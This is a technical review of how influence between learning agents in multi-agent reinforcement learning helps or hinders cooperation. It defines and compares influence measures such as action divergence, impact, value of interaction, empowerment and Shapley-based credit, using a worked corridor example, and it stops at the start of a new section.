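# When influence between agents helps or hinders cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

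## Influence and cooperation between learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program, usually a neural network, that picks an action, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Each agent's actions change what the others do, can do, learn or receive as reward, and this report calls any such effect influence.

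*Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) studies two agents on a grid with a wall across the middle that has a single gap. Each agent has its own target cell. The pair loses 1 point every step and gains 10 once both agents stand on their targets. In one version, the agents cannot come within a cell of each other, so they cannot cross the gap at the same time. An agent that stands aside lets its partner through and can then follow, but if it lingers in the gap, its partner cannot pass and the pair loses a point for every step of the delay.

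Mistakes are harder to recover from in other corridors. In the railway benchmark of *Flatland Competition 2020* (2021), trains cannot reverse, so two trains that meet head-on stay stuck for the rest of the episode. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) has a passage too narrow for robots to move around each other, where they must decide beforehand whether to enter and may have to back out.

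An agent can influence another by standing aside or by blocking its way, but only standing aside raises the group's reward. The amount of influence between agents is therefore a poor guide to how well they cooperate. The question is when influence raises or lowers the group's reward.

### The Markov game

The standard model is the Markov game. At time $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$. In the corridor, the state is the positions of both agents. Each of $N$ agents chooses an action, and these form the joint action $a_t = (a_t^1, \dots, a_t^N)$. A transition function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function $r^i(s_t, a_t)$ gives agent $i$ its reward.

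Agents often see only part of the state. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o^i$, and its policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$ is its rule for acting: a probability for each action, given what it observes. The return of agent $i$ is the sum of its rewards over an episode, $G^i = \sum_t r_t^i$. In training, agents usually maximise a discounted version of it,

$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r^i(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

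where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. That matters in games where greed pays now and the damage comes later.

The transition function and the reward function both depend on the joint action. Agent $i$ controls only one component of that action, so the other agents' actions also affect its state transitions and rewards.

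### Four routes of influence

Blocking works through the physical state. The route is closed when the transition function splits into separate pieces, one per agent:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i} P_i(s'_i \mid s_i, a^i).$$

Under transition independence, each agent's part of the state depends only on its own previous part and its own action, so no agent can influence the other agents' transitions (*A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning*, 2014). Sintes and colleagues built a second version of their corridor that meets this condition by letting both agents occupy the same cell. Agents can also help each other through the physical environment. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which one agent sits in a closed box and another can either open it or go on eating apples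 outside.

An agent can also influence another by changing what it observes. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) gives the matching condition that rules this out, which is that each agent's observations are independent of what the others do. Without that condition, even movement can become a signal. In one game of Jaques and colleagues, an agent came to move only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour that could not see the apple could infer from the movement that there was one. A movement or message can also distract an agent by drawing it away from where it would have earned more reward.

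Rewards are a third route of influence between agents. In the corridor where agents pass through each other, a slow agent still reduces its partner's reward by one point per step, because the two share one reward. Many games also include actions designed to change another agent's reward, such as fines and gifts. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) gave agents a beam that acts physically, removing its target from the game for 25 steps without directly changing anyone's reward. In the same line of research, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used a beam that subtracts points from its target.

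Finally, agents can influence each other through learning. In Q-learning, a basic method, an agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-term value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After it takes the action, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it moves the estimate a little towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$. This rule has no term for other agents, but $r$ and $s'$ depend on what they do. If one agent always gives way at the corridor, its partner therefore learns from experience that charging ahead works. Researchers call an agent a naive learner if it treats the others as part of the environment. Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how such a learner changes.

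A single act can influence an agent through several of these routes. A fine immediately lowers the target's reward, and if the target then learns to avoid whatever preceded the fine, its policy also changes.

### Shared reward, pure conflict and mixed motives

What an agent can gain from influencing others depends on how its rewards relate to theirs. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three cases.

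When all agents share a reward, $r^1 = r^2 = \dots = r^N$, no agent can gain by harming another. Blocking in the corridor of Sintes and colleagues is therefore a failure of coordination. Such failures are hard to unlearn because the shared reward depends on everyone's actions at once, so an agent cannot easily tell what it contributed.

In pure conflict, rewards sum to zero at every step, so the collective return is zero whatever the agents do. Influence can move reward from one agent to another, but it can help or harm a group only when that group is a team playing against other teams.

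Mixed-motive settings lie between pure cooperation and pure competition. Du and colleagues illustrate them with football. All the players on a team want to win, but if each earns a bonus for every goal they score, a player may shoot when a pass would have been better. If the opposing manager then offers a much larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, the players' private interests directly oppose their team's, and the game becomes a social dilemma.

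For two players who can each cooperate or defect, four payoffs settle whether a game is a social dilemma: $R$, the reward to each when both cooperate; $P$, the punishment to each when both defect; $T$, the temptation payoff of a player who defects against a cooperator; and $S$, the "sucker" payoff of that cooperator. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, state the conditions as follows:

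- $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
- $T > R$ (greed), or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

Greed is the wish to exploit a partner who cooperates. Fear is the wish to avoid exploitation by a partner who does not. Three classic games combine these motives differently:

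| Game | $R$ | $S$ | $T$ | $P$ | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player whose opponent cooperates earns 4 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason like this end with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each. When one of two cooperating players switches to defection, that player gains 1 point and the other loses 3, so the pair's total drops from 6 to 4. If the other player switches too, the total drops to 2.

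In the payoff table, a player cooperates or defects with a single move, but in a Markov game either one takes a policy carried out over hundreds of steps. Leibo and colleagues therefore replaced moves with policies and the table's entries with long-term payoffs, which they estimated by running trained policies against each other. If these payoffs satisfy the inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to larger groups. Everyone cooperating must still pay a player more than everyone defecting, and more than being exploited. Fear then means that defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it pays more when many do.

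### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the research on mixed motives uses two gridworld games that Hughes and colleagues described in 2018, each with five agents. An agent sees a window of 15 by 15 cells and earns 1 point per apple.

Cleanup is what economists call a public goods problem, here with five agents. Apples grow in a field supplied by a river in another part of the map. Waste enters the river with probability 0.5 at each step, until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a threshold they stop growing. Each episode begins just past that threshold, so no agent earns anything until one leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning earns no points, so an agent that stays in the field while others clean earns more than they do. If all five stay, none of them earns anything.

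In Harvest, the chance that an apple grows back at a given spot depends on how many apples remain within two cells of it: 0.05 per step with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. Stripping a patch from three apples to one raises the average wait for a new apple at a spot from 20 steps to 200, and taking the last one ends growth there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Every agent does best in the short run by picking fast. Harvest is a commons problem in which agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked, rather than by doing a chore as in Cleanup.

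Both games include the fining beam. A hit takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, so the group immediately loses 51 points, the value of 51 apples. Under the original rules, a miss carries no penalty. A fine can benefit the group overall only through learning, if it changes later behaviour enough to gain the group more than 51 points.

To check that the games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues made some agents defect in Cleanup by removing their ability to clean, and made some cooperate in Harvest by barring them from picking apples where they were sparse. They then plotted Schelling diagrams, which show how much a cooperator and a defector each earn as the number of other cooperators changes. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of diagram to verify newer versions of both games. These versions run on graphics processors, and agents train in them at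 least 50 times faster than in an earlier suite.

### What counts as helping

The most widely used score is the collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards over an episode:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{N} G^i.$$

Some papers divide it by the number of agents or of time steps, which changes the scale and nothing else when those numbers are the same. Perolat and colleagues set three further measures beside it: equality, sustainability and peace. Equality is

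$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |G^i - G^j|}{2N \sum_{i} G^i}.$$

If five agents collect 20 apples each, $E$ is 1. If four collect 25 each and the fifth collects none, it is 0.8, and if one agent takes all 100, it is 0.2. The formula requires a positive total reward, and heavy fines can make the total zero or negative. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. In a 1,000-step episode, steady picking gives a value near 500, while collecting every apple at an even pace in the first 200 steps gives about 100. Peace, which applies to games with a time-out beam, is the average number of agents per step that a beam has not removed from play.

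The extra measures are needed because a high total can hide a failure. In some of Jaques and colleagues' runs of Harvest, one agent never learned to pick apples, and the collective return was very high because the other four had one fewer competitor. They discarded those runs and, in a separate analysis, multiplied the collective return by equality. There is little agreement on measures beyond these few scores. Du and colleagues found that most papers use their own task-specific measures, and Guo and colleagues likewise count river tiles cleaned in Cleanup and apples left standing in Harvest.

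A score alone does not show that one agent helped, because helping implies a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, make the comparison explicit for an AI assistant. They measure how much control a bystander has under the assistant's learned policy and under a stated reference policy, such as acting at random, with the same people in the same environment. The same device works for the collective return. Write $\pi^{-i}$ for the policies of all agents other than $i$, and $\pi^i_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference behaviour. The influence of agent $i$ is then

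$$\Delta = U(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) - U(\pi^i_{\text{ref}}, \pi^{-i}).$$

Influence helps if $\Delta$ is positive and hinders if $\Delta$ is negative. The sign can depend on the reference. For example, an agent that gives way clumsily in the corridor may help compared with one that wanders at random, but hinder compared with one that times its crossing well.

Acts that look hostile can also help cooperation. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, a forerunner of Harvest, agents learned within about 900 episodes to pick apples so fast that the supply began to run out. At the low point, they gathered less than half of what they had gathered at the start, when they moved at random. They then learned to use a time-out beam to remove each other from the game. As they did this more often, fewer agents were picking at any moment, and the apples survived. The collective return recovered and ended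 slightly above its starting level. The beam's apparent benefit is therefore large relative to the low point but small relative to random movement. Neither comparison isolates the beam's effect, because the agents' other behavior was changing too. A control experiment with the beam switched off comes closer to isolating it, and the policies learned there were much less sustainable.

That control also differs from the formula for $\Delta$ because it includes the effects of learning. Yang and colleagues keep the other parties' policies fixed while they swap the assistant's, which leaves out whatever those parties might learn in response. Perolat and colleagues train every agent from scratch without the beam. The two methods can give opposite answers for a fine that immediately takes 51 points from the group and can make up for them only by changing later behaviour.

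## How influence is measured

The difference $\Delta$ is one number for everything an agent does, so it does not show which of the agent's actions mattered or whom they affected. Researchers use narrower measures to score single actions or to find out which agents depend on which. Many of these measure the size of an effect but not whether it helps or hinders, so they can rate blocking another agent as highly as giving way to it.

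A single crossing of the corridor is enough to compare them. Agent $k$ stands at the gap and either steps aside or blocks. Agent $j$ sees what $k$ does, then moves forward with probability 0.9 if $k$ stepped aside and 0.1 if $k$ blocked. Moving forward gets $j$ through only when the gap is clear.

### Effects on what another agent does

Jaques and colleagues compare two distributions over $j$'s next action. One is the distribution given what $k$ actually did. The other is the average over everything $k$ might have done in the same situation:

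$$c^{k \to j} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\, p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j) \,\Big\|\, \sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\, p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j) \Big].$$

Here $s^j$ is what $j$ observes. The counterfactual actions $\tilde a^k$ are the alternatives open to $k$ at that moment, each weighted by how often $k$ takes it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \| q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If there are several other agents, $k$'s score is the sum over all of them.

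Suppose $k$ steps aside half the time. Then $j$'s average chance of moving forward is 0.5, and stepping aside scores

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

Blocking gives the same two terms in the opposite order, so it also scores 0.37.

Now suppose $k$ blocks nine times in ten. The average chance of moving forward drops to 0.18, so stepping aside scores 1.24 and blocking scores 0.03. Stepping aside scores higher only because it is rarer, not because it helps. If $k$ instead steps aside nine times in ten, the scores swap.

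The average of these scores is the mutual information between the two agents' actions. By definition,

$$I(A^k; A^j \mid s) = \sum_{a^k, a^j} p(a^k, a^j \mid s) \ln \frac{p(a^k, a^j \mid s)}{p(a^k \mid s)\, p(a^j \mid s)}.$$

Write the joint probability as $p(a^k \mid s)\, p(a^j \mid a^k, s)$. The factor $p(a^k \mid s)$ cancels inside the logarithm, which leaves

$$I(A^k; A^j \mid s) = \sum_{a^k} p(a^k \mid s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\, p(a^j \mid a^k, s) \,\big\|\, p(a^j \mid s) \big].$$

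Mutual information is the average score of $k$'s acts, weighted by how often $k$ performs each. With $j$'s responses fixed, it is 0.37 nats when $k$ blocks half the time, 0.15 when $k$ blocks 10% or 90% of the time, and zero when $k$ always does the same thing. An agent rewarded only for mutual information would therefore block half the time, and an agent that always gave way would score zero even though it would be the better partner. Jaques and colleagues, who add the score to agents' rewards in Cleanup and Harvest, acknowledge that an agent may influence another in uncooperative ways.

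Computing the score requires knowing how $j$ would have responded to actions $k$ did not take. Jaques and colleagues get this in two ways. The simpler way is for the training program to read the probabilities directly from $j$'s policy. This requires $k$ to act before $j$, so some agents can only influence and others can only respond. In the second, each agent learns a model that predicts the others' next actions from what it has seen them do. Any agent can then influence any other, one step later. Because the predictions are poorer for agents out of sight, $k$ receives the score only when $j$ is in view.

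Either way, the calculation must also account for $j$'s observation and memory, because two agents walking towards the same apple have correlated actions even if neither has affected the other. The measure does not require any agent's reward. This makes it easy to apply, but also means that it does not show whether the influence helps or obstructs.

### Effects on what another agent earns

Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from $j$'s return instead. Let $Q^j(s, a)$ be the long-run return that $j$ can expect after joint action $a$ in state $s$, and let $a^{-k}$ be the actions of everyone except $k$. Their impact sample is the largest return that $k$ can cause $j$, minus the smallest:

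$$U^{k \to j}(s, a) = \max_{\tilde a^k} Q^j(s, a^{-k}, \tilde a^k) - \min_{\tilde a^k} Q^j(s, a^{-k}, \tilde a^k).$$

Averaging this over the joint actions that agents take in one state gives the state impact measurement. Averaging over states as well, according to how often the agents visit them, gives the total impact measurement:

$$\mathrm{TI}^{k \to j} = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, U^{k \to j}(s, a).$$

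Pieroth and colleagues work with tasks that run forever, so their $Q^j$ adds up how far each of $j$'s rewards is above or below $j$'s long-run average reward per step. That average cancels in the subtraction.

Suppose $j$ gets a reward of 1 for getting through the corridor. Its expected reward is 0.9 if $k$ steps aside and 0 if $k$ blocks, since $j$'s occasional attempts to move forward then fail. The impact when $k$ chooses is 0.9, regardless of how often $k$ blocks. The total impact is lower because it includes steps at which $k$ has nothing to decide. If every crossing takes two steps, one for $k$'s choice and one for $j$'s, the total impact is 0.45.

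In practice, an agent has only an estimate of $Q^j$. If the estimate is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, its maximum and minimum are each off by at most $\varepsilon$, so the total impact, which is the difference between them, is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. For example, if the estimate is accurate to within 0.05, an impact of 0.9 would be estimated at between 0.8 and 1.0.

Estimation error is a bigger problem when the true impact is zero than when it is large, because the highest of several noisy estimates nearly always exceeds the lowest, and the difference looks like influence. Pieroth and colleagues saw this in randomly generated five-agent games, where the final errors were larger when more of the agents were independent of one another.

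The method needs $j$'s rewards and a record of states and of all agents' actions, but not the other agents' policies or a model of the environment. The convergence proof also assumes that every agent occasionally tries every action in every state.

Pieroth and colleagues also tested the measure on a game in which three agents collect coins on a 10 by 10 grid. A coin is worth 1 point to whoever picks it up. Agent 2 loses 2 points when agent 1 takes one of its coins, and agent 3 loses 2 points when either of the others takes one of its coins. Agent 1 loses nothing when others take its coins. The agents learned to collect every coin they could. Agent 1 had a high estimated impact on all three agents, agent 2 on itself and agent 3, and agent 3 mainly on itself. These estimates matched the pattern of penalties, although the measure had no access to the rules.

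In this game, a high impact on another agent largely reflects theft. The impact measure does not distinguish help from harm. If an agent's rewards were multiplied by −1 and everyone's behaviour stayed the same, the impact on that agent would not change, because its best and worst outcomes would swap.

Subtracting an average instead of a minimum restores the direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, do this with a measure they call the value of interaction. They begin with an information measure for the physical route of influence, which scores a transition by

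$$\ln \frac{p(s_j' \mid s, a)}{p(s_j' \mid s_j, a^j)},$$

where $s_j$ is $j$'s part of the state and $s_j'$ is what it becomes. The numerator takes $k$'s position and action into account, and the denominator averages over them. Under transition independence the two are equal, and the score is zero.

In the corridor, this measure can be a very poor guide to helping. If $k$ blocks half the time, nine in ten of $j$'s forward moves are into a clear gap. A successful move therefore scores $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$, while a move into a blocked gap, which leaves $j$ in place, scores $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$. Blocking $j$ scores about twenty times as much as letting it through because $j$ rarely walks into a blocked gap.

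The value of interaction keeps the structure but replaces the log-probabilities with returns:

$$\mathrm{VoI}^{k \to j} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, Q^j(s, a, s_j') - Q^j_{*}(s_j, a^j, s_j') \,\big].$$

The term $Q^j_{*}$ is $j$'s expected return given $j$'s own state and action, averaged over what $k$ might have been doing. When $k$ blocks half the time, that average is 0.45 at the moment of $k$'s choice. Stepping aside is then worth $0.9 - 0.45 = +0.45$ to $j$, and blocking is worth $0 - 0.45 = -0.45$. If $k$ blocks nine times in ten, the values are +0.81 and −0.09. Their sizes still depend on how often $k$ blocks, but their signs are correct in both cases.

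The value of interaction is zero even when $k$ affects $j$, because it is an average over $k$'s acts, each compared with $k$'s own average. Wang and colleagues write that it is zero only when $k$ affects neither $j$'s transitions nor its rewards. In the corridor, however, $j$'s reward depends heavily on $k$, and the value is $0.5 \times 0.45 - 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0$. With the nine-in-ten blocker it is $0.1 \times 0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.09$, which is also zero. Influence therefore has to be read from the difference for a single act. The measure can still guide training, because the learning rule of Wang and colleagues uses stored copies of the averages and updates them only periodically. Between updates, acts that leave $j$ better off than usual become more probable.

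Computing the value of interaction requires both agents' states and actions, two models of how $j$'s state changes, and an estimate of $j$'s value function. In the version Wang and colleagues use to train teams, $j$'s return also includes a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so early in training an action can count as valuable simply because it sent $j$ somewhere new.

A more recent approach estimates size and direction separately. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, take the situation at time $t$, replace only agent $i$'s action with an alternative, and use a learned model to roll both versions forward. They write $d_{j,h}$ for the distance between teammate $j$'s predicted states $h$ steps later, averaged over the alternatives. The effect score is

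$$\text{effect}_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \big( w_1 d_{j,1} + w_2 d_{j,2} + \dots + w_H d_{j,H} \big),$$

with weights $w_h$ that sum to 1. Looking several steps ahead matters because giving way often has no visible effect at first. The score has no sign, so Yu and colleagues multiply a rescaled version of it by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate opens wider when the team's advantage, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, is larger, meaning that the step went better for the team than the value function predicted.

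On three maps of a StarCraft combat benchmark, teams trained with this signal won 88.8% of battles on average, compared with 84.4% without the gate and 75.6% for the underlying learning method without any influence reward. Rewarding all effects therefore helped these teams, and filtering the effects helped them further. In a predator–prey task, removing the gate cut the final return from 57.6 to 47.3. The number of steps the model looked ahead mattered at least as much as the gate. Teams won 82.5% of StarCraft battles with one step, 88.8% with three and 68.2% with ten. The win rate fell at ten steps because the model's errors accumulate until large and small effects look alike.

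However, the gate is the same for every agent at a given step. If $k$ blocks $j$ just as a third agent does something useful, the gate opens and $k$ receives the reward for its large effect on $j$.

### How much the choice of partner matters

Some researchers study the influence of whole policies or settings rather than single actions. Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner (2019), in *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a system to use its own reward and the settings of the systems around it to detect influence while running, even when those systems belong to someone else. In one of their examples, two robots use a two-man saw. Each can push or pull, and the saw moves only if one pushes while the other pulls.

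If both robots choose at random, the saw moves half the time whether the partner pushes or pulls, so the partner's choice alone doesn't predict the reward. But once a robot's own choice is known, the partner's choice determines whether the saw moves. A measure of influence on reward therefore has to hold the affected agent's behaviour fixed.

The Level of Influence does so. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Interaction Level Between Agents Helps Cost-efficient Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the mutual information between an agent's total reward $R$ and its partner's policy $\vartheta$, given the agent's own policy $\varphi$:

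$$I(R; \vartheta \mid \varphi) = \sum_{\phi} P(\phi) \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\, P(R \mid \theta, \phi) \,\big\|\, P(R \mid \phi) \big].$$

The Level of Influence is zero if the agent earns the same whoever it plays with. In the corridor, suppose $k$ is equally likely to be a partner that always steps aside or one that always blocks. $j$'s chance of earning the reward is 0.9 with the first, 0 with the second and 0.45 on average, which gives a Level of Influence of 0.53 nats. It would still be 0.53 if $j$ lost a point for getting through instead of earning one, as long as both agents behaved as before, because mutual information depends on how well the partner's identity predicts the reward, not on the reward's size or sign.

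Estimating the score requires a pool of partners and many games. Chen and colleagues train agents against copies of themselves, save versions from different stages of training, pair them and build a histogram of rewards for each pair. They tried this in four two-player games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt, on four maps each. In Stag Hunt, the score was 1.43 on a medium-sized map and 1.06 on one with obstacles.

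The score was meant to predict where training with varied partners helps, and it did so fairly well. On the medium Stag Hunt map, an agent trained with varied partners improved by 8.1 points on an index of average gain, compared with 2.0 on the map with obstacles. Within each game, the correlation between score and improvement was between 0.86 and 0.99. But each correlation is based on only four maps, and many of the differences in score are no larger than the spread between estimates. In a more practical test, dividing a fixed training budget according to the scores beat an even split in three of the games but made no significant difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

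Chen and colleagues warn against comparing scores between games with different rewards. The score also cannot include the effects of behaviour that is missing from the set of partner policies.

### Influence an agent could have

An agent that always steps aside has zero mutual information with $j$, although it could stop $j$ at any moment. Empowerment counts that unused power. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives a compact form for an agent in state $x$, which for discrete actions and states reads

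$$C(x) = \max_{p(a \mid x)} \sum_{a, x'} p(a \mid x)\, p(x' \mid x, a) \ln \frac{p(x' \mid x, a)}{p(x' \mid x)}.$$

The sum is the mutual information between the action and the next state. The maximum is over every probability distribution the agent could use to choose its actions, and the agent need not follow the one that achieves it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) states explicitly that the maximising policy only scores the state and does not predict behaviour.

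When each action has only one possible outcome, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can bring about, according to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). If the gap is clear, $j$ can end up on either side, so its empowerment over one step is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the gap is blocked, $j$ can only stay where it is, so its empowerment is $\ln 1 = 0$.

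The empowerment formula does not specify what to assume about other agents, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the single-agent version does not carry over directly. If $k$ blocks half the time, $j$'s empowerment is 0.22 nats when $j$ must choose its action before seeing what $k$ does, but averages 0.35 nats when $j$ can see what $k$ does first.

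Transfer empowerment applies the same idea to one agent's power over another. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, define it as

$$\mathcal{E}^{k \to j}(s_t) = \max_{\omega^k} I(a^j_{t+1}; a^k_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\omega^k$ is a hypothetical policy for $k$. In the corridor, the maximum is at an even mix, so the transfer empowerment is 0.37 nats whatever $k$ really does. An agent that gives way every time keeps the full score, where its actual mutual information is zero. This removes the incentive to block now and then just to keep one's actions informative. It does not make the measure any better at recognising help. If $j$ charged ahead whenever $k$ blocked and held back whenever $k$ moved away, the result would still be 0.37, and van der Heiden and colleagues, who use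 it to train teams, say plainly that empowerment is indifferent to whether $j$'s reaction is a good one.

The standard way to find the maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes. For each action, the algorithm computes the divergence between that action's outcomes and the current average outcome, then multiplies the action's probability by the exponential of that divergence. It rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 and repeats the process. In the corridor, these divergences are the scores that Jaques and colleagues use. If $k$ initially blocks nine times in ten, the scores of 1.24 and 0.03 raise the probability of stepping aside from 0.10 to 0.27 in one round, and further rounds move it towards one half.

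The algorithm requires the outcome probabilities of every action, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of actions and steps. Van der Heiden and colleagues instead train neural networks to estimate a lower bound. Transfer empowerment is calculated for pairs of agents, so the number of calculations also grows with the square of the number of agents.

The change in $j$'s own empowerment shows whether $j$ has gained or lost options. When $k$ steps aside instead of blocking, it raises $j$'s empowerment from 0 to 0.69. Yang and colleagues use drops in empowerment to detect when an assistant disempowers a bystander. However, an added option may be worthless. A second gap that led only to a dead end would raise $j$'s empowerment as much as one that led to $j$'s target.

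### Credit without rewards

Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) start from this objection in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that helping another agent often means making its best choice obvious, which can leave it with fewer options worth considering. Their Intended Cooperation Values adapt the Shapley value, a method from game theory that credits each player with its average marginal contribution.

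Agents in a Markov game act at the same time, so Selmonaj and colleagues process the recorded actions one by one in a random order $\sigma$. When agent $i$'s turn comes, they compare the situation of the agents still waiting, $C_\sigma^i$, before and after its action:

$$\Phi_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_\sigma \big[\, \nu(C_\sigma^i, s_{\text{after}}) - \nu(C_\sigma^i, s_{\text{before}}) \,\big].$$

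The function $\nu$ can take several forms:

- Value: the sum of the waiting agents' expected returns, $\sum_j V^j(s)$.
- Certainty: $\sum_j \big( \ln |\mathcal{A}^j| - H(A^j \mid s) \big)$, where $|\mathcal{A}^j|$ is the number of actions open to $j$ and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly $j$ spreads its probability over them.
- Consensus: how similar two agents' action probabilities would be if both stood in the same position.

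Only the value version requires information about rewards. The others need only policies and a record of states. Selmonaj and colleagues wanted to know whether certainty could replace value when rewards are unavailable.

In the corridor, the change in $j$'s certainty does not show whether $k$ helped or hindered. If $j$ was undecided before $k$ acted, its certainty rises by 0.37 nats whether $k$ steps aside, which makes $j$ sure of going, or blocks, which makes $j$ sure of staying. The value version, measured from the average of 0.45, gives +0.45 when $k$ steps aside and −0.45 when $k$ blocks.

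The experimental results were similarly mixed. In a foraging game, three agents had to surround the same apple and then load it together. When one agent took the cell below the apple, it became clearer to the others where to stand, and their certainty and expected returns rose. Certainty and value also moved together on average over 500 episodes. In a game of tag, a predator's approach made the prey more certain that it should flee, but the prey's prospects worsened. Selmonaj and colleagues conclude that gains in certainty can be good or bad for the agent concerned.

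They also analysed simulated football. Just before one goal, opponents had been lowering the ball player's certainty and expected return, while teammates made the player more certain about shooting. Averaged over 50 matches, neither group had a noticeable effect on certainty or expected return. Averaging can hide influence in the few moments that decide a match. The method also becomes laborious in large games, where someone has to reconstruct the states between one agent's action and the next.

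### Which measures can tell help from harm

The scores below are for a $k$ that blocks half the time. "Returns" means either observed rewards or a learned estimate of future ones.

| Measure | Score in the corridor | Main data needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence in $j$'s actions (Jaques and colleagues) | 0.37 for either act | $j$'s policy, or a model of it | Whether $j$ gains or loses |
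| State impact (Pieroth and colleagues) | 0.9 for the choice as a whole | $j$'s returns, everyone's actions | Which act is the good one |
| Value of interaction, per act (Wang and colleagues) | +0.45 aside, −0.45 blocking | $j$'s returns, models of transitions | Average effect, which cancels here |
| Level of Influence (Chen and colleagues) | 0.53 for the pair of partners | Many games with varied partners | Direction and size of the reward |
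| Transfer empowerment (van der Heiden and colleagues) | 0.37 for the choice as a whole | $j$'s responses to all of $k$'s actions | What $k$ actually does, and whether it helps |
| Intended Cooperation Value, certainty (Selmonaj and colleagues) | +0.37 for either act | Policies and states | Whether $j$ is sure of something good |
| Intended Cooperation Value, value (Selmonaj and colleagues) | +0.45 aside, −0.45 blocking | $j$'s returns and states | Effects on agents already processed |

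Only the measures that subtract one return from another distinguish the two acts, because a measure built from probabilities alone contains no information about what $j$ wants. Probability-based measures can still show where influence exists, which is useful to know before collecting the data needed to judge it.

As with $\Delta$, the sign depends on the reference. If $k$ blocks half the time, $j$ gets 0.45 in expectation, which is 0.45 more than if $k$ always blocked and 0.45 less than if $k$ always gave way.

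An action that is good for $j$ may still be bad for the group. Suppose $k$ could pick an apple worth 1 point by staying in the gap. If $k$ steps aside, $j$ gains 0.9 points and $k$ loses 1, so the collective return falls by 0.1. Under a measure that counts only the effect on one recipient, this would still count as help. Measuring the effect on the group requires adding up the effects on every agent, including the one that acts.

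The scores in the table also leave out learning. If the wall had a second gap, $k$ might teach $j$ to use it by repeatedly blocking the first, and then neither would have to wait. The score would still count each block as a loss to $j$ and omit the time saved later.

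## Removing a rival: the Gathering and Wolfpack games

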